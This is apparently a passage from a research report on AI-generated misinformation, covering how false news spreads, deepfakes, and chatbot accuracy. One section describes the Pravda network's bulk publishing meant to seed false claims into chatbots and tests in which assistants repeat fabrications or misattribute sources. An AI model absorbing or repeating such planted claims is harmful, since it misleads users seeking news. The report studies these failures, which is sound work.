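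The people spreading false claims had fewer followers than those spreading true ones, so large accounts could not explain the difference in spread. Vosoughi and colleagues suggested novelty as an explanation instead. In a sample of the claims, the false ones differed more than the true ones from what users had seen in the previous 60 days. Replies to false claims also expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers did not claim to have shown that novelty causes retweets.

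Automated accounts could not explain it either. Bots accelerated true and false claims by about the same amount, and the main findings held with or without them. Bots still added to the volume. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* found that the proportion of automated accounts was similar across types of news, but that the automated accounts spreading fake news were much more active than the others.

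Fact-checkers choose what to check, so the true claims they cover may not be typical of true news. To test whether this affected the results, the study had three students independently judge another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking site had covered, and the results were nearly the same. The study also counted any factual assertion in a tweet as news and did not judge intent, so its findings describe false claims in general, including urban legends and honest mistakes as well as fabricated news.

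Later work suggests a simpler explanation for this result. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) compared true and false cascades that had reached the same number of people. According to Stanford News (2021), a true story and a false one that had both reached 100 people were impossible to tell apart by the pattern of their spread. A platform therefore cannot identify a false story from the shape of its cascade. Juul and Ugander concluded that true and false stories differed mainly in infectiousness, which corresponds roughly to R. In the simple model, the expected number of shares ten steps from the original is R to the tenth power, or about 0.35 when R is 0.9 and 0.11 when R is 0.8. This is why slightly more infectious stories produce much deeper chains without any special mechanism.

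In some datasets, falsehoods do not spread further than true claims. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reviews studies in which posts that Community Notes identified as misleading drew fewer reposts, quotes and replies than posts judged not misleading. Users probably write notes defending a post only when it is already prominent and controversial, so the posts judged not misleading would be an unusual comparison group. Fact-checked true claims may be unusual in a different way, so neither kind of study supports a general conclusion about whether falsehoods or true claims spread further.

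### How AI-generated falsehoods spread

Researchers have also studied whether AI-generated posts spread further than other misleading posts. Drolsbach and colleagues collected 82,076 posts on X that had received a Community Note rated helpful between January 2023 and January 2025. Using a language model to analyze the notes, they classified 6,024 of the posts (7.3%) as AI-generated.

On average, the AI-generated posts received 40% more views, 17% more reposts and 48% more likes than the other misleading posts. After Drolsbach and colleagues adjusted for topic, tone, format and account characteristics, the advantage fell to about 12% for views and 19% for likes, but barely changed for reposts, at about 16%. So part of these posts' success comes from ordinary features, such as having more pictures and videos and being more often about entertainment. A 16% advantage is small, since raising R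 from 0.9 to about 0.913 in the earlier simple model would produce it.

The accounts behind the AI-generated posts had an average of 596,000 followers, compared with 882,000 for the other posts. The AI-generated posts also seemed less believable. When Drolsbach and colleagues had a language model rate believability, it put 77% of them in the lowest category, compared with 62% of the rest. Some users probably liked these posts without being fooled, so high engagement does not mean that many people believed them.

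*The Synthetic Media Shift* uses newer Community Notes data, up to January 2026, to study viral posts. It counts a post as viral if its combined reposts, likes and replies are in that month's top 1% among the noted images or videos. It then divides a category's share of viral posts by its share of all posts, so a score of 1 means the category goes viral as often as one would expect.

| Type of misleading post | Images | Videos |
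|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Edited | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Miscaptioned | 0.91 | 0.97 |

A score of 1.56 means that if AI-generated images made up 10% of the noted images in a month, they would make up 15.6% of the viral ones. Their success came mainly from likes, while miscaptioned pictures and videos drew relatively more replies and reposts. The cascade model would leave out much of this because a like does not pass a post to anyone directly, though it can prompt a ranking system to show the post to more people.

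AI-generated posts also circulated longer than miscaptioned ones before anyone wrote a note about them. The median delay was 11.3 hours for AI-generated videos and 9.1 hours for miscaptioned videos. The gap for images was similar.

Both studies suggest that AI-generated material gets modestly more engagement, but they rely on the same system on one platform. Neither can include fakes that nobody recognised, which may be the most convincing ones. Both are observational, so they cannot establish that AI caused the extra engagement.

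For other platforms, outsiders mostly have view counts for networks that investigators have already found, such as the TikTok accounts targeting Singapore. These counts can be large, but outsiders would need to compare them with counts for similar videos made without AI to tell whether AI increased the views.

### Copying between platforms

A post can lose important information when someone copies it to another platform. On 20 November 2026, a TikTok account posted a video of enormous waves sweeping over the beachfront at Gordon's Bay, South Africa. TikTok showed it with the label "Contains AI-generated media". Three days later, an account called BNS Media posted the video on Threads, a social network owned by Meta, with a caption that described the waves as real and warned of possible flooding and property damage.

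Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found no established news outlet reporting such waves. In the video, vehicles sat on what looked like residential buildings, and water gathered around them without damaging the buildings. A powerful spring tide had hit the town in September 2023, but footage of that event did not match the video. A viewer who vaguely remembered the real tide might have found the video more plausible.

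The label disappeared because TikTok displays it in its app, beside the video. A person who downloads or records the video gets a copy without the label, and the next platform has to identify it as AI-made again. Files can also carry hidden information about their origin, but platforms often remove it on upload. Lead Stories checked for Google's invisible watermark, SynthID, and found none, which shows only that that watermark was not detectable.

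BNS Media had also added its own watermark and text to the Threads version and used hashtags such as "bnsnews", so a clip that TikTok had labelled as synthetic now looked like a news report. The person who made the original may not have intended to deceive anyone. Lead Stories did not establish whether BNS Media copied the video from that TikTok account or found it elsewhere, or whether BNS Media knew the video was synthetic.

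Copying also makes it hard to tell how far a fake has spread. Each upload starts a new chain of shares with its own view count, and a correction attached to one copy does not appear on the others.

### How an AI assistant repeats a fabrication

An AI assistant can pick up a false claim from its training data or from a web search. Training happens before the assistant's release, so a false claim learned then may persist until the company retrains or corrects the model. When the assistant searches the web, it turns the user's question into one or more searches, retrieves some of the results, and bases its answer on them, so it could repeat claims from a fabricated article published only hours earlier.

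In an August 2025 example described by The Decoder, a technology news site, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The Russian operation Storm-1516 had invented the remark. A search for such a specific phrase is likely to return pages that repeat the story, because reporters seldom cover remarks that were never made. The chatbot then has to detect that the sources are unreliable, or that no credible outlet has reported a remark that would have been news.

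Researchers call a topic with little reliable coverage a data void. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, explains that once a story has spread through enough fringe sites, AI systems that summarise those sites reinforce it. Several sites repeating one another can look like independent confirmation, which is one reason CopyCop's sites cite each other. NewsGuard reported in 2024 that 67% of leading news sites asked AI chatbots not to use their pages, which may widen data voids and could leave the chatbots with worse sources.

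### The Pravda network

The Pravda network may be an attempt to exploit AI systems. Its sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages, and publish little or nothing original. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat. NewsGuard later counted about 150 sites, around 40 of them in Russian with web addresses referring to regions of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

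The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 10,000 a day, yet it seems to have had few readers. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the network's sites. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, inferred that the intended audience was AI systems. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing material in bulk in the hope that large language models (LLMs) will absorb and repeat it.

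In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots, tested on 15 false stories the network had spread, repeated the false claims 33% of the time. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* counts at least 207 provably false claims among the network's narratives and says that the network's content enters the training data of major chatbots.

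*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) found something very different. Researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, repeating each one several times to allow for random variation. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers citing a Pravda site treated the claim as unverified or disputed, though about a third of these presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

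All 34 citations came from prompts about obscure claims, and none from the three prompts about widely debunked ones. If the network had changed which claims the models generally present as true, its sites should have appeared across more of the prompts. The researchers therefore attributed the citations to data voids. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

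Their own test covered only 13 prompts on a single day. The two explanations also overlap. Anyone who invents an event creates a data void, because nobody else has covered it, and a large network can fill that void before fact-checkers notice. The evidence suggests that the network's 3.6 million articles have not broadly changed chatbots' answers. But the network could still supply false answers when people ask about stories it invented, which they are most likely to do after seeing one on social media.

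Developers can try to keep such material out of training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages, reports that its developers removed Pravda sites and other domains under EU sanctions from the training data. An assistant built on such a model could still find the same sites in a live search.

### How often assistants get the news wrong

Tests of AI assistants in 2025 and 2026 produced very different results, largely because they asked different questions. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) asked about false claims then circulating in the news. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint experiment with NewsGuard, used false stories promoted by Russia, China and Iran. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, asked ordinary news questions for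 *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims, four chatbots | 5% of answers supported the claim |
| EBU, 2025 | Ordinary news questions, four assistants | 45% of answers had at least one significant problem |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten false claims in the news, 11 chatbots | More than 28% of answers repeated the claim |
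| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions about 15 state-backed falsehoods, six chatbots | About 75% of answers debunked the claim |

The EBU's error rate is the highest of the four because it covers many kinds of error. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW, one of the participants, says the reviewers did not know which assistant had written each answer, and typical questions included "Can Trump run for a third term?" According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 31% of answers had serious problems with sourcing, such as missing or incorrect attribution, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. An assistant can therefore misreport genuine journalism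 without retrieving a fabricated article. The results describe the assistants of 2025, which had already improved somewhat since an earlier BBC study.

NewsGuard's figures come closer to measuring how often chatbots repeat fabrications, but they fluctuate. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that chatbots repeated false claims in response to 18% of questions in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as companies gave them live web search. Much of the increase came from chatbots answering more questions, but the rate also rose among the questions they answered, from about 26% to 35%.

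The lower figure for January 2026 deserves little weight. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that the combined rate of false answers and non-answers fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July. Each round tests only ten claims, so the choice of claims can easily move the result by several percentage points.

How chatbots handle false claims also depends on the product and the language. In 2026, NewsGuard found that leading chatbots spread pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk such claims 53% of the time. When NewsGuard asked Anthropic's Claude about pro-Kremlin falsehoods as an ordinary user might, it repeated them 15% of the time and cited Russian state-affiliated media in every case.

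NPR also compared chatbots with traditional search engines. It counted a search engine as failing only if every relevant link on the first page of results repeated the falsehood uncritically. Even by this generous standard, search engines failed to challenge falsehoods more often than chatbots did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked the claims most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's usually failed to. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

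That objection has some merit, because the tests measure how assistants answer questions about a falsehood, not how often people ask them. But context may not help if it comes too late. When NPR asked about a false report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*. The report actually came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had never published it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

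People also ask AI assistants whether a picture or video is real, but the answers are unreliable. When NewsGuard tested three leading chatbots on videos made with Sora, the chatbots failed to recognise the videos as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of prompts. During the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, X users asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, about wartime footage. Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes answered correctly by citing professional fact-checkers, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026).

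Grok could cite those fact-checkers only because they had already published something. Even then, a chatbot can still get the answer wrong. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots gave misinformation about fakes and false claims both before and after it had published articles on them.

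## How much of it people see, and whether they believe it

Researchers measure the reach of fabricated news by counting items, views or people, and the three counts often give different impressions. The Pravda network, for example, published millions of articles but seems to have had few readers. The TikTok videos about Singapore and Malaysia averaged about 6,000 views each, but the number of people who saw each one may be lower, because one user can watch a video several times and automated accounts can add views.

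Averages can mislead too. Suppose 1,000 people see fabricated stories 1,000 times in total, or once each on average. If ten of them account for 800 of those views, the other 990 share the remaining 200, so at least 790 people have seen none of the stories.

### Small audiences before generative AI

Those proportions match the findings of *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), which linked about 16,000 accounts to voter records and estimated what had appeared in each user's feed. 1% of the users accounted for 80% of the exposures to fake-news sources, and 0.1% accounted for nearly 80% of the sharing. The most exposed users tended to be older, conservative and highly engaged with politics.

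Untrustworthy websites reached many Americans before the 2016 election but made up a small share of the news they read. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 US election* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2020) used browsing records to estimate that 44% of American adults visited at least one such site in the final weeks of the campaign. These sites supplied only about 6% of the news articles people read, and 62% of the visits came from the fifth of Americans with the most conservative reading habits. Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023) repeated the analysis for the 2020 election and found that the share of adults who visited such a site had fallen to 26%.

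In *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020) included television in their measure of media consumption. They estimated that news of all kinds made up at most 14% of Americans' daily media consumption and fake news 0.15%, or about 1% of the news.

All of these studies identified fake news by the website it came from. That method suited the fake-news sites of 2016, but it misses synthetic videos watched inside TikTok and false answers from AI assistants, because neither involves a visit to a fake-news site. The old estimates therefore do not measure how much AI-generated fabrication people see now.

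The newer figures, such as AI's share of misleading X posts or of European fact-checks, mostly count items rather than views. Both cover only material that someone had already caught or chosen to check, and neither can be used to calculate AI's share of what people see.

### AI in the 2026 midterm advertisements

The best running count of synthetic media in an election comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, an American research group that tracks political advertising. It looked for AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads by following news reports, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and having its staff watch for AI visuals. The table combines its first count, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), with two later ones.

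| Date in 2026 | Ads identified | Spending on them | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | Not given |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | More than 70% |

The September figures are from the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The October spending figures are from the project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), and the other October figures are from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The project had detected less than $50,000 in spending on AI ads in 2024. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level and attributed 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups.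 The 90% may describe spending instead, because in October the Republican share was 81% of the ads and 88% of the money.

The Wesleyan Media Project considers its totals undercounts because it is often impossible to tell whether an ad used AI, and no federal rule requires a disclaimer. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) blames the missing disclosures on a patchwork of state laws. The true share of AI ads that lack a disclaimer is probably above 70%, because a search for disclaimers will find most of the ads that carry one, while an undisclosed ad is counted only if a journalist or researcher notices the AI.

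Many of these ads don't mislead viewers about anything important. According to Rogelberg, some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Others went much further. In the Texas Senate race, an ad for the Republican Ken Paxton showed a synthetic version of the Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. The ad was a deepfake but not fabricated news, because nobody presented it as journalism.

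Spending is also a poor measure of how many people saw the ads, because a dollar buys far more viewers in some places than in others. In May, the AI ads accounted for about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that congressional and gubernatorial campaigns had spent on advertising. Nobody has published an estimate of how many voters saw deceptive deepfakes rather than innocuous AI-generated scenes, such as a handshake.

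### Does demand limit misinformation?

Fake news had small audiences in 2016. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that a lack of supply was never the reason, which suggests that producing more of it with AI would not enlarge those audiences much. According to the paper, the people who consume a lot of misinformation are a small minority, often strongly partisan or distrustful of institutions, and the internet already offers them more of it than they can read. Extra articles would mainly compete with other misinformation for these readers, while everyone else would continue to get most of their news from mainstream outlets.

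They made similar arguments about quality and personalisation. Forgers could already write convincing articles and edit photographs, and simple methods served them well enough. Tailoring a message to an individual makes it only a little more persuasive, and the message still has to reach that person. Reliable news organisations can also use AI to improve their own work.

Some later evidence fits this argument well. NewsGuard keeps finding more AI content farms, but Simon, Altay and Mercier would predict a glut of unread articles. Miscaptioned pictures and videos still outnumber AI-generated ones in X's Community Notes, even though generators are now cheap and good.

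The popularity of fake war footage is harder to explain by demand from committed consumers of misinformation. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the BBC's verification team reported in *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* that the three most-viewed fake videos it found had more than 100 million views combined. An audience that size probably extends well beyond that group. Demand for false political articles may be small and stable, but demand for footage jumps when a war starts, before many genuine pictures exist. Video feeds also show clips to users who never searched for them.

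Even so, 100 million views does not mean 100 million people watched, and some of those who did will have recognised the fakes. It is also unclear what they would have watched otherwise. Before AI generators were widely available, people passed off old clips and video-game scenes as real footage, so AI may have replaced other fakes more than it added to them.

Paid advertising is a clearer exception, because a campaign can pay to show an ad to people who had no wish to see it. The sceptical argument is therefore strongest for websites and written articles, and weaker for video feeds during a crisis and for political ads. Researchers could test it properly by recording what a representative group of people sees in its feeds, as the earlier studies did for web browsing.

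### Measuring discernment

Exposure to fakes matters less if people recognise them. Researchers often report the share of fakes that participants catch, but this can be misleading, since a person who calls everything fake will catch them all. Signal detection theory lets researchers measure how well people tell fake news from real news separately from how inclined they are to call anything fake.

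Let H be the share of fakes that people call fake, and F the share of genuine items that they also call fake. Discernment is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If people call fakes and genuine items fake equally often, d′ is 0 and they have no discernment. A higher d′ means they separate the two better.

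Suppose that people catch 70% of fakes and wrongly reject 30% of genuine items. A warning about deepfakes then raises the first figure to 80% and the second to 42%:

- Before the warning, d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.30) = 0.52 + 0.52 ≈ 1.05.
- After the warning, d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.42) = 0.84 + 0.20 ≈ 1.04.

The warning made people more suspicious of everything and barely changed their ability to tell fake items from genuine ones, so it seems to have worked only if one looks at the fakes alone. The harm is largest where fakes are rare. In a feed of 1,000 items with 50 fakes, people who see the warning catch five more fakes (40 instead of 35) but also reject 114 more genuine items (399 instead of 285).

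### How well people recognise synthetic media

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), the broadest review of how well people detect deepfakes, combined 56 papers covering 86,155 participants. The preprint, *As good as chance*, reports an overall accuracy of 55.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.9% to 62.1%, so the result is statistically compatible with guessing.

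| Medium | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the four media means little. Diel and colleagues also calculated from odds ratios that participants had only a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake, which they call worse than chance. A reluctance to call things fake could produce this number, so it doesn't show that people would do better by reversing their answers. If half the items were fake and overall accuracy was 55.5%, people who caught 39% of the fakes would have wrongly called only 28% of the genuine items fake, for a d′ of about 0.3. This rough reconstruction, which combines figures from somewhat different sets of results, suggests that people are weak at telling fakes from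 genuine items and tend to trust what they see.

A newer review of still faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found an accuracy of 56.1%, with participants doing better on real faces than on deepfakes. Stockner and colleagues conclude that people perform above chance, while Diel and colleagues conclude that they perform at chance, but the two estimates are less than one percentage point apart. They disagree about whether a small advantage over chance is distinguishable from zero. Either level of accuracy would be of little use to someone judging a single picture.

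Some fakes are much easier to detect than others, which averages hide. *Is this real?* cites studies of deepfake video in which accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* describes an older experiment in which participants detected 71% of the poor fakes but only 24% of the good ones. People also recognise deepfake faces less well when the picture is upside down or partly covered, so they seem to respond more to the whole face than to small flaws. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of faces and reports that untrained people often performed near chance on high-quality fakes.

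In most of these experiments, researchers tell participants to look for fakes, which few people do while scrolling. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* describes a test closer to ordinary viewing. One group watched five genuine videos, and another watched four of them plus a deepfake. The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary. About a third of each group said yes (34.1% of the first and 32.9% of the second), so the deepfake made no detectable difference.

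Individuals' guesses about what is fake can be better than chance. In *Warning*, a study of synthetic speech, individual listeners scored about 74% on a measure for which 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation of real and fake clips. Averaging many listeners' answers about each clip raised the score to about 95%, because it cancels mistakes that differ from one listener to the next. Averaging would not help with a fake good enough to fool most people in the same way.

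### Flawed videos and credibility

People can fail to identify a fake and still not believe it. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) examined both identification and belief in three online experiments, run in 2023 with 333, 355 and 365 American adults. Each participant watched one version of a video in which an unknown actor lectured about viruses, then rated how accurate, authentic and believable it was from 1 to 7. Participants also said whether they thought the video was digitally altered, and could answer "I don't know".

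In the first experiment, Wegmann and colleagues distorted a video without AI by laying a semi-transparent copy of the picture over the original, which produced a double image. Average credibility fell from 6.2 to 5.8, and 74% of those who saw the distorted video thought it was altered, compared with 14% of those who saw the original. Viewers also found the distorted video much harder to watch, rating its ease at an average of 57 on a scale from 0 to 100, against 87 for the original. The differences in credibility and ease were both statistically significant, but the reported effect sizes are larger for credibility, which is hard to reconcile with these averages and may be a mix-up.

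The second experiment compared versions of the video with a fainter double image, an echo on the voice, or sound that lagged a second behind the picture. The share of viewers who suspected alteration was 63% for the double image, 41% for the delayed sound and 23% for the echo, against 10% for the untouched video. None of the three altered versions was significantly less credible than the untouched one, although the double image and the delayed sound scored lower on credibility than the echo.

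For the third experiment, Wegmann and colleagues used AI to replace the lecturer's face, voice or both. The last column of the table gives a rough d′ calculated from their results, with "I don't know" counted as not calling the video fake.

| Version | Thought it was altered | Did not know | Thought it was unaltered | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine recording | 14% | 39% | 47% | – |
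| Synthetic voice | 32% | 38% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Synthetic face | 42% | 31% | 27% | 0.9 |
| Synthetic face and voice | 54% | 28% | 18% | 1.2 |

Viewers thus had some ability to spot the fakes, but nearly half of those who saw the fully synthetic version did not call it altered, and more than half of those who saw the genuine recording could not say it was unaltered. People would probably do worse with a current generator, because these fakes were crude by current standards. The software animated a small square portrait, which the researchers then pasted onto the original footage.

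Viewers rated only the version with both a synthetic face and a synthetic voice as significantly less credible than the genuine recording, with an average of 5.6 compared with 6.2. That is still a high score, and viewers learned as much about viruses from that version as from the original. The lecture's content was the same in every version, so rating it lower because of the face did not give viewers a more accurate understanding of viruses.

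In all three experiments, people who thought the video was altered found it less credible, and the link was strongest in the third. Wegmann and colleagues conclude that suspicion lowers a video's credibility whether or not the video was manipulated. But the correlation alone doesn't show which came first, since people who already doubted the lecture may have been more likely to suspect tampering. Each condition also used a single neutral video, and viewers may react differently to a video of a politician they know.

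### Deepfakes compared with text

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested with some 5,700 Americans whether people are more likely to believe a deepfake than the same claim in a simpler form. They invented a political scandal and presented it to different participants as a deepfake video, an audio recording or a written headline. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed that the scandal had happened, as did about the same share of those who heard the audio or read the headline.

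Genuine video has a small advantage over text. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) showed 7,609 Americans persuasive political clips from a set of 72, either as videos or as detailed transcripts. People were more likely to believe an event had occurred when they saw it on video. Video's additional effect on their attitudes and intentions was much smaller.

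The fake videos may have had no such advantage because deepfakes have visible flaws. If these flaws make a video less credible, as they did in the virus lecture, they could cancel the credibility it gains from being a video. Better generators would then make deepfakes more believable than text, up to roughly the level of real footage. Wittenberg and colleagues' results suggest that even then, attitudes would change only slightly.

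Whether people believe a fake depends heavily on whether it fits what they already think. Godulla and Hoffmann (2025), in an editorial for *Studies in Communication and Media*, cite experiments in which people found misleading deepfakes more credible when the content seemed plausible to them. Some deepfakes do not depend on viewers believing they are real. In 2024 Elon Musk shared one in which Kamala Harris, then running for president, appeared to call herself a "diversity hire". Godulla and Hoffmann cite it as a fake that illustrates a criticism its sharers feel is true.

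AI-written text deserves as much attention as video. Research cited in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) indicates that language models can write falsehoods as persuasive as those written by people. If text persuades about as well as a deepfake, a forger may choose between them based more on which one a platform will show to more people.

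### Whether warnings remove the effect

A warning can fail because people do not know which item it applies to. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* describes an experiment with sets of five videos. In a second part of the experiment, the researchers told participants that at least one video was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake and nothing else, and the others chose at least one genuine video.

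A warning about a specific video avoids that problem but doesn't remove all of the video's influence. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or some other wrongdoing. Participants who received a warning relied on the confession less, but many still used it when judging the person's guilt, including some who said they believed the warning.

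Psychologists have long seen the same thing with written corrections, and call it the continued influence effect. People who accept that a statement was false still use it in their reasoning, perhaps because it left a vivid impression or because they have nothing to replace it with. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters who recognise a campaign ad as AI may still be influenced by the misinformation in it. Warnings therefore reduce the effect of a deepfake without removing it. Whether the short AI labels on platforms also reduce it is a separate question.

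### Training people to tell the difference

Training and other aids can improve detection somewhat. In Diel and colleagues' review, accuracy averaged 65.1% in tests of aids such as practice with feedback, support from AI detectors, and exaggerating a deepfake's flaws. Stockner and colleagues found 62.2% accuracy in experiments that tried to improve detection of fake faces. Giving people only advice or examples has achieved less. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites a study in which teaching detection strategies brought small improvements at best. In *Warning*, hearing examples of synthetic speech beforehand raised listeners' scores only from 73.8% to 75.5%. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, 2025) reviewed attempts to improve detection and also found mixed results.

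Training people to look for visible flaws also becomes outdated as the generators improve. An alternative is to teach them to judge the claim itself, which they do much better than they judge faces. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined studies from 40 countries and found that people rated true news as clearly more accurate than false news, but were more inclined to doubt true news than to believe false news. Training that only adds doubt could therefore make people doubt true news even more.

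Several interventions seem to have made people more sceptical without making them better at separating true from false. Some interventions teach people manipulation techniques in advance, often through a game, which researchers call inoculation because it resembles a vaccine. One reanalysis that Guo and colleagues cite found that such games increased players' scepticism but not their ability to tell true from false. A later meta-analysis based on signal detection did find an improvement in that ability. In another trial, inoculation against emotional manipulation helped only when the researchers also reminded people to think about accuracy. Results for media-literacy tips also conflict. A study in the United States and India found better discernment, while another evaluation found more scepticism.

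Guo and colleagues designed their own training to avoid this side effect. They had a language model identify the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, then grouped the tactics into 13 types. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion were the most common, each appearing in about 65% of the claims. The resulting "playbook" shows how often each type occurs and which types tend to appear together. The full briefing adds a reminder that true claims can use the same tactics.

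In a test of the briefing, 749 American adults each received one of five briefings or controls, then rated how believable they found 20 claims on a scale from 1 to 7. Seven of the claims were true, and the other 13 were false and written by an AI model. Discernment was measured as the gap between a person's average ratings of the true and false claims.

The full briefing widened this gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant. The chance that a person rated a random true claim above a random false one rose from 76% to 80%, which was barely significant. The benefit was concentrated in topics that people said they did not know, where the gap widened by 0.42 points, compared with 0.04 for familiar topics. Belief in true claims stayed at almost exactly 5.1 in every group, so the briefing did not make people doubt true claims.

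In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, answer as 50 invented Americans whose profiles came from real survey responses. The same briefing widened the model's gap by 1.29 points, more than five times the average change among real participants. In another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, teaching the tactics without the reminder reduced discernment because it lowered the model's ratings of true claims. Guo and colleagues found no such reduction among real participants.

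They also used simulated readers to test whether a forger could exploit the playbook. Using the playbook raised the average believability of AI-written falsehoods from 2.68 to 2.94 out of 7, still below the 3.13 for similar false claims that had circulated. Briefing the simulated readers lowered believability by more than the playbook had raised it. But the models responded to the training much more strongly than people did, so this result is weak evidence that briefing would protect people equally well.

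The gain among people is also uncertain. Of the people assigned to learn the tactics, 85% finished, compared with 92% of the others, so the finishers may have been unusually motivated. Guo and colleagues did not test whether the benefit lasts or extends to falsehoods written by humans. A person has to complete the lesson before seeing the false claim, and people who volunteer for such training may not belong to the small, heavily exposed groups that need it most.

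## What fabrication does to trust in genuine journalism

A fake that nobody believes can still harm true reporting. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, they have a reason to doubt genuine recordings, and anyone caught on a genuine recording has an excuse to call it fake. Both effects depend on how common people think fakes are, which may differ greatly from how often they see one.

### How fakes weaken genuine recordings

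Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a rumour that a minister took a bribe, and everything else known about the case gives it a 20% chance of being true. If the minister took the bribe, there is a 50% chance that a video of it will appear. If not, a convincing video can appear only if someone fakes one, and f is the probability of that. For a person who sees a convincing video, the probability that the bribe happened is

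(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × f).

- If f is 1%, this is 0.1 / 0.108, or about 93%.
- If f is 10%, it is 0.1 / 0.18, or about 56%.

The video could be genuine in both cases. It persuades less in the second only because a fake was more likely to turn up.

Viewers have to rely on their own estimate of f. If the true figure is 1% but alarming news coverage has convinced them it is 10%, they will trust genuine videos far too little, even if they have never seen a deepfake. Viewers who still assume 1% when the figure has risen to 10% will trust videos too much. Some loss of trust is therefore a correct response to better forgeries, so a fall in trust is not automatically harmful.

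The probability that a video is fake also varies from case to case. Forgers have more reason to fake footage of a head of government taking a bribe than of a parish councillor taking one. Video may therefore lose the most value as evidence in the most important disputes.

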